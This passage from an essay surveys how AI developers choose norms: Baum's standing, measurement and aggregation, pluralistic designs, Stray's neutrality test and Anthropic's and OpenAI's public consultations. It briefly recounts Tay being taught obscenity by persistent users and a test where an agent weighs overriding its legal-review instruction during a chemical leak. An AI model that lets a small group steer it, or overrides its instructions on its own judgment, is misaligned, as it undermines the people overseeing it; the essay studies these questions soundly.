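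Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best model's accuracy in predicting the same people's other decisions rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. When coin flips were allowed, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. After this training the models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a definite choice, and they failed to flip one in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

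## Who decides which norms an automated system follows

Every training method in the previous section starts from people's judgments. Before developers can collect any, they have to make three choices, each of which can settle the outcome in advance. Seth Baum (2020) calls these choices standing, measurement and aggregation in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. Standing is whose views count, measurement is how to find out what those people think, and aggregation is how to combine their views.

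One of Baum's examples is the default speed of a self-driving car. Driving fast suits the people inside, while driving slowly uses less energy, which is better for almost everyone else. Suppose a town has 100 people, 40 of whom own self-driving cars. When asked how the cars should drive, 25 owners and 15 non-owners say "fast", while 15 owners and 45 non-owners say "slow". Of the 60 people who say "slow", 20 drive fast themselves.

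| Design | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone, and count one answer each | 40 | 60 |
| Ask only the owners | 25 | 15 |
| Watch how everyone drives | 60 | 40 |
| Ask everyone, and count every reply, when supporters of fast driving reply twice | 80 | 60 |

The first design produces a 60% majority for slow driving. The second changes standing, the third changes measurement, and the fourth changes aggregation. Each of these changes reverses the result. The last design resembles what happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter. A small group of persistent users taught it to be obscene, although many other people didn't want that.

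Baum argues that designers can't avoid these choices by telling the system to work out the answers itself, because the method it uses already depends on those answers. A vote about who may vote has the same problem. Women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

### Whose views count

Patients, doctors and taxpayers are the obvious people to consult about scarce medical treatment, but for other systems it is harder to decide whom to include. About a quarter of the world's people are under fifteen, and elections exclude them. People not yet born could vastly outnumber those alive now, but a system that learns only from the living will probably neglect them, because most people care less about the distant future than about the present. Baum also considers a robot that looks after livestock, which may treat the animals worse than human farmhands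 do if it learns only from farm managers. Sufficiently advanced AI systems might deserve a say too, but they can be copied, so giving each copy a vote could let them outvote everyone else.

For some systems, perhaps only the user's norms should count. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik give the example of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants their phone to block images of it. If the phone followed the average opinion of all users, it would override this person on a matter that mostly concerns them. The developer could still set limits, such as making the phone refuse to help with crimes.

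Letting users choose the values a system follows works less well when a decision affects other people. If Ana and Ben each had an assistant that followed its owner's values, the hospital would receive a well-argued request from each but have only one dose to give. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that in such cases some people, such as doctors in medical triage or elected representatives of those affected, may deserve a special say because of their role.

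Resnik and Hosseini also want people to remain responsible for important decisions. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Resnik & Hosseini on Debatable Alignment* (2026), they think the risk of a system acting against human values depends on how autonomous it is, how complex its task is and how much people's values differ about that task. People disagree a lot about the dose case, so they would presumably advise letting the system inform a doctor, who then decides. Ben's family would at least have somebody to question. But the doctor has a norm too, so the result may depend on who is on duty. This approach also wouldn't work for a car that is about to crash, because there is no time to consult anyone.

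The developer could also choose the values and answer for them. This makes it clear whom to blame, but it gives a few people a power that nobody voted to give them. Gabriel (2020) warns in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology could lead to domination, even if the doctrine were true.

The group that counts can also change after the developer has chosen it. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that if a system follows the values of everyone alive, someone could change its behaviour by killing the people who disagree with them. Milder methods include asking loaded questions and drawing voting districts to favour one side. Baum adds that some ways of changing a society's values, such as moral education, are good. Designers therefore need a standard for telling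 good influence from bad, and they can't get it from the society's combined values, because the influence has changed those values.

### How to measure what people think

People's answers depend heavily on how they are asked. Seth Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value a future gain than a present one. The discount rates ranged from −6%, meaning people value the future gain more, to infinity, meaning they don't value it at all. Some of the variation arose because the studies covered different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from the methods. Depending on which study a designer picked, the system could give the future a great deal of weight or none.

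When people's words and actions conflict, either could reflect their real view. Someone who drives fast but says everyone should drive slowly may be a hypocrite, or may sincerely regret their own driving. The designer has to decide which to believe, and may be tempted to choose whichever gives the result the designer prefers.

One proposed solution is to measure what people would think after careful reflection. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful system should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful thought that having children is always wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. One philosopher's conclusion is weak evidence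 about reflection, and Baum accepts that such cases may be rare. But the designer would still have to decide how long the imagined reflection lasts and whether people reflect alone or in a group, and these choices could change the result.

Gabriel's more basic objection to relying on measurement is that people can be mistaken about what is right. Gabriel thinks designers should look for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. Even if designers found the true theory, they probably couldn't convince everyone else of it by evidence and argument. Gabriel considers three ways of finding such principles, and each runs into difficulties in the dose case.

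Designers could start from principles that people already share, and human rights are the best candidate for such an overlapping consensus. The right not to be attacked has very wide support but gives no guidance on most decisions. Rights to goods such as health care are less widely supported. They give more guidance, but a right to health care would not settle which of the three patients gets the only dose, because all three could claim it.

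Designers could also ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they were. This is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which stops anyone from favouring their own position. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and might insist that it benefit the worst off. But the veil doesn't determine how people behind it should deal with risk. Neuman (2026) notes in *Justice After Identity* that the economist John Harsanyi used a similar device to reach utilitarianism, assuming that each person has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises their expected benefit.

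In the dose case, Harsanyi's assumptions favour L. A person with a one in three chance of being each patient could expect to gain 10 years under L, 6.9 under E and 0.7 under N. A person who cared most about the worst-off patient might choose N, because Ben will otherwise die this week. The veil removes self-interest, but the hundred people's disagreement wasn't based on self-interest.

Finally, Gabriel suggests letting people discuss and vote on the principles. This could give the principles a legitimacy that good arguments alone can't provide, since people would have actually endorsed them. But it also requires a voting rule, and Gabriel acknowledges that the paradoxes of social choice may return.

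### How to combine the views

Conitzer and colleagues think social choice theory should guide these decisions. Developers already combine people's preferences when they train a reward model, so they would do better to deliberately choose the rule for doing so. Conitzer and colleagues expect this to make systems fairer, more accurate on questions of fact and more widely accepted.

A developer can combine people's conflicting judgments in two ways. In one, a jury ranks several answers to each prompt, and the developer combines the rankings with a chosen voting rule before training begins. In the other, a model learns to predict each person's ratings from features such as age or country. The developer then simulates a representative population and combines the simulated ratings.

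The simulated population could correct for a pool of raters who don't resemble the people the system affects. But the developer must decide which features matter. If the model uses age and country but not religion, it will treat a devout Canadian and an atheist Canadian of the same age identically. A religious minority could then lose much of its influence without anybody deciding to exclude it.

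Baum and Slavkovik argue that combining people's views moves the moral decision rather than removing it. Designers choose who votes and by which rule, instead of choosing between L, N and E. In profile A, a developer who knew the rankings could get E by choosing the Borda count, and telling patients that "society decided" would hide that choice.

Moving the decision can still be worthwhile, especially if the developer chooses the rule before seeing anyone's rankings. People who reject E may then accept a rule that happened to select it. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject voting, but they want designers to state their assumptions, let people challenge them and be ready to revise them. Conitzer and colleagues, who discuss at length whom to ask and in what form, could accept all of this. The remaining disagreement seems to be mostly about how much social choice theory can contribute, since it can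 show which properties each rule has but not which properties matter most when a patient's life is at stake.

### Systems that represent several views

If combining everyone's views into one answer loses too much, a system could represent several views instead. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) lists three such designs: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. All three are easier to apply to a conversation than to a decision.

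| Design | When someone asks who should get the dose | When the system must assign the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Overton: present the range of reasonable views | It explains L, N and E | It has no answer |
| Steerable: adapt to a stated view | It answers according to the norm the user names | It follows the norm of whoever controls it |
| Distributional: match the population's views | It gives L's answer 40% of the time, N's 35% and E's 25% | It draws lots between the norms |

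The Overton design is named after the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society treats as respectable. Somebody has to decide where that range ends. It would presumably exclude supporters of selling the dose to the highest bidder, as well as many people whose views later generations accepted. Still, the design avoids a fault that Neuman finds in current systems, where one moderate answer can hide the fact that people's judgments form separate clusters based on incompatible values.

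A steerable system follows its user's values but may never expose the user to anyone else's. A distributional system represents opinion accurately over thousands of conversations, but someone who asks once sees only one view and may mistake it for the system's considered advice.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a test for answers on controversial topics. Researchers ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. The best answer has the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, a standard Stray calls "maximum equal approval". Suppose one answer about the dose satisfies 95% of L's supporters, 80% of N's and 50% of E's, while another satisfies 70% of each. The first answer satisfies more people, about 78 of the hundred against 70, but the second does better on Stray's test.

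Stray developed this test because a simpler standard, that a neutral system should never change anyone's mind, fails when people ought to change their minds. In an experiment in early 2024, conversations with several language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Developers could train a system to have no such effect, but that system might hide good arguments or lie.

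Equal approval gives a side with five people as much influence as a side with sixty. That seems right if the aim is to describe each view fairly, since a small side's position is as easy to misrepresent as a large one's. But the result then depends heavily on what counts as a side. If E's supporters split into those who want a single draw and those who want a draw weighted by age, they become two sides, and an answer must satisfy both. A side could also gain by calling every answer unfair until the answers favored it.

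The test also doesn't work for actions. N's supporters can agree that an answer describes N fairly even if it describes L just as fairly, but they can't agree that giving the dose to Ana is right. Each of the hospital's four options has at least two camps against it, so if researchers asked people whether they approved of the action itself, the level of approval shared by all camps would be zero for every option.

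### When the system has to act

Libert and colleagues tested language models in situations where they had to do more than describe both sides. In one, an AI agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but an engineer asks it to intervene at once. In another, the model must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it must decide whether to answer a customer's question about data directly or only link to the privacy policy.

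Both choices in each situation were defensible, so the researchers tested whether each model chose consistently rather than scoring which choice it made. They rewrote each situation in five ways without changing any morally relevant fact, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran each combination a hundred times. Changing only the wording shifted how often a model took an action by as much as 99 percentage points. None of the nine models behaved coherently across all three situations.

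This is a problem no matter whose norms a system is supposed to follow. Suppose the hundred people held a well-run vote and adopted N. If the system then treated Ben or Ana depending on how a nurse phrased the request, the vote would have done very little to determine who was treated. A hospital would need to test the system on its own cases, because success in one of the three situations did not predict success in another.

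### Choosing a method by its moral risk

In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) sorts the proposals into three groups by how they use information about the disagreement. Moral solutions apply a theory or a set of principles and largely ignore who disagrees with whom. Compromise solutions use this information to find a fair outcome, for instance by voting. Epistemic solutions treat people's views as evidence of what is morally true.

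To set the dose, a designer who adopted a moral solution might apply principles that people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. One who preferred a compromise might use the Borda count. One who preferred an epistemic solution might make the system 40% confident in L, 35% in N and 25% in E, and have it weigh how bad each possible mistake would be. Robinson thinks moral solutions are the weakest, because they either require agreement that people may never reach or impose one side's theory. Choosing between compromise and epistemic solutions is harder, since supporters of either can claim that it gives everyone a say and avoids extreme decisions.

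People may also disagree about which kind of solution to use, and a system could treat that disagreement the same way it treats disagreement about norms. In Robinson's example, people disagree about whether the law should require seat belts. The system might take their views about method as evidence, conclude that a vote is the right way to settle the matter, and hold a vote that results in a small fine. But the designer has to give the system some method to begin with, and can't wait for everyone to agree on it.

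Robinson proposes starting with the method that carries the least moral risk, judged by how likely it is to go wrong and how bad the error would be. Which method that is often depends on the quality of the information. A vote based on health care views inferred from people's Amazon purchases would probably be riskier than a system that consulted moral philosophers, but with better data on the public's views, the vote might be less risky.

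This advice is most useful for rejecting methods that everyone has reason to fear. It is less useful for settling the dispute between the camps, because they disagree about which mistakes are worst. N's supporters think the worst mistake is to let Ben die this week, while L's supporters think it is to give up 28 years of life by treating Ben instead of Ana. Each camp will judge a method's risk by its own norm, so asking them to minimise moral risk may lead them back to the same disagreement.

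### Can one system be fair to everyone?

Some recent papers argue that no method can make a single system fair to everyone it affects. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), which studies AI agents negotiating over resources, infers from Arrow's theorem that "no debate protocol can guarantee a collectively fair outcome". This inference assumes that the agents could have any combination of rankings, and that a procedure is fair only if it meets all of Arrow's conditions. But a rule can violate one of those conditions without being unfair to anybody. The Borda count, for example, violates independence but gives equal weight to each of the hundred people's rankings.

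Libert and colleagues hold that one system cannot be fairly aligned with several stakeholders, and they cite a separate paper of theirs for the argument. They connect the difficulty with Sen's paradox, in which protecting people's individual choices can conflict with a preference that everyone shares. They think the problem disappears when all the stakeholders prefer the same option and every relevant authority permits it. So the argument seems to require that the parties disagree and that each has a protected right to decide something. Many real systems meet that description. A medical assistant might have to respect a patient's right to refuse treatment, a doctor's right not to perform a procedure and a hospital's control over its budget. The dose case doesn't fit, because none of the hundred people has a personal right to decide who gets the dose.

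*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that agreement on a fair procedure is not enough, because other sources of misalignment remain even if everyone consulted accepts it. AI systems also depend on labour, data and natural resources. The hundred people could all be satisfied with how the hospital's system chooses patients, while the workers who labelled its training data had no say. This is a good objection to calling the procedure sufficient, but it doesn't show that including more people would be impossible.

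If one system can't represent everyone fairly, several might. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, propose systems of many agents that reason about each other's values and negotiate, as residents, developers and planners do over land use. Conitzer and colleagues compare using several systems to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for the evening. They also note that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that separate systems with different goals may conflict. In the hospital, three agents representing L, N and E could negotiate, but somebody would have to decide in advance what happens to the dose if they failed to agree.

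Even if these arguments are right, some designs are more unfair than others. If a hospital director secretly programmed the system to follow the director's own norm, the hundred would have a much stronger complaint than if they had lost an open vote.

### What AI companies have done

Companies that train language models have to choose norms before this debate is settled. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. The researchers who wrote an early version said they did so "in a fairly ad-hoc way", according to Conitzer and colleagues.

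In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write an alternative to the company's constitution for its AI models. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Most statements had broad support, but participants fell into two groups with different opinions. Statements that put the common good above individual rights, or individual liberty above collective welfare, did not win enough support across the groups, so the organisers left them out. Anthropic estimated that the public's constitution overlapped with its own by about half. It trained a small research model on each. The two models had similar abilities, and the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added a principle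 from this work, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

All three of the choices Seth Baum describes affected this result. Only Americans had standing, although people in many countries use Claude. Voting on one statement at a time measured which principles people liked, but not which they would give up when two conflicted. Requiring agreement across both groups prevented either from overriding the other, but it also removed the questions on which they disagreed. A system trained on the remaining principles would still encounter those questions, and something else in its training would determine how it answered.

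Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution published in January 2026 with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but without a public vote. The constitution asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political questions by default, and to care about acting in ways that people with very different views could reasonably accept. If the parties responsible for Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic bases this authority on its current legal and social responsibility for Claude and claims no special wisdom. This reasoning is close to the view that developers should choose the values and be accountable for them.

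OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In 2025, OpenAI reported that it had consulted more than 1,000 people from a range of countries. Participants ranked four possible answers to sensitive prompts and explained their preferences, and OpenAI compared their rankings with what the Model Spec would recommend. The two mostly matched. OpenAI staff turned the differences into proposed changes, adopted some, and rejected or postponed others. For example, participants were more willing than OpenAI to let the models write political material tailored to particular groups, but the company kept its restriction because of the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion.

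Neither consultation bound the company in advance, so participants could advise it but not overrule it. This is defensible, since a thousand people answering short questions could approve something unlawful or dangerous without realising it. A company that wanted to share more of its power could say beforehand which questions the public's answer would settle, and publish its reasons whenever it departed from the public's advice on the rest.
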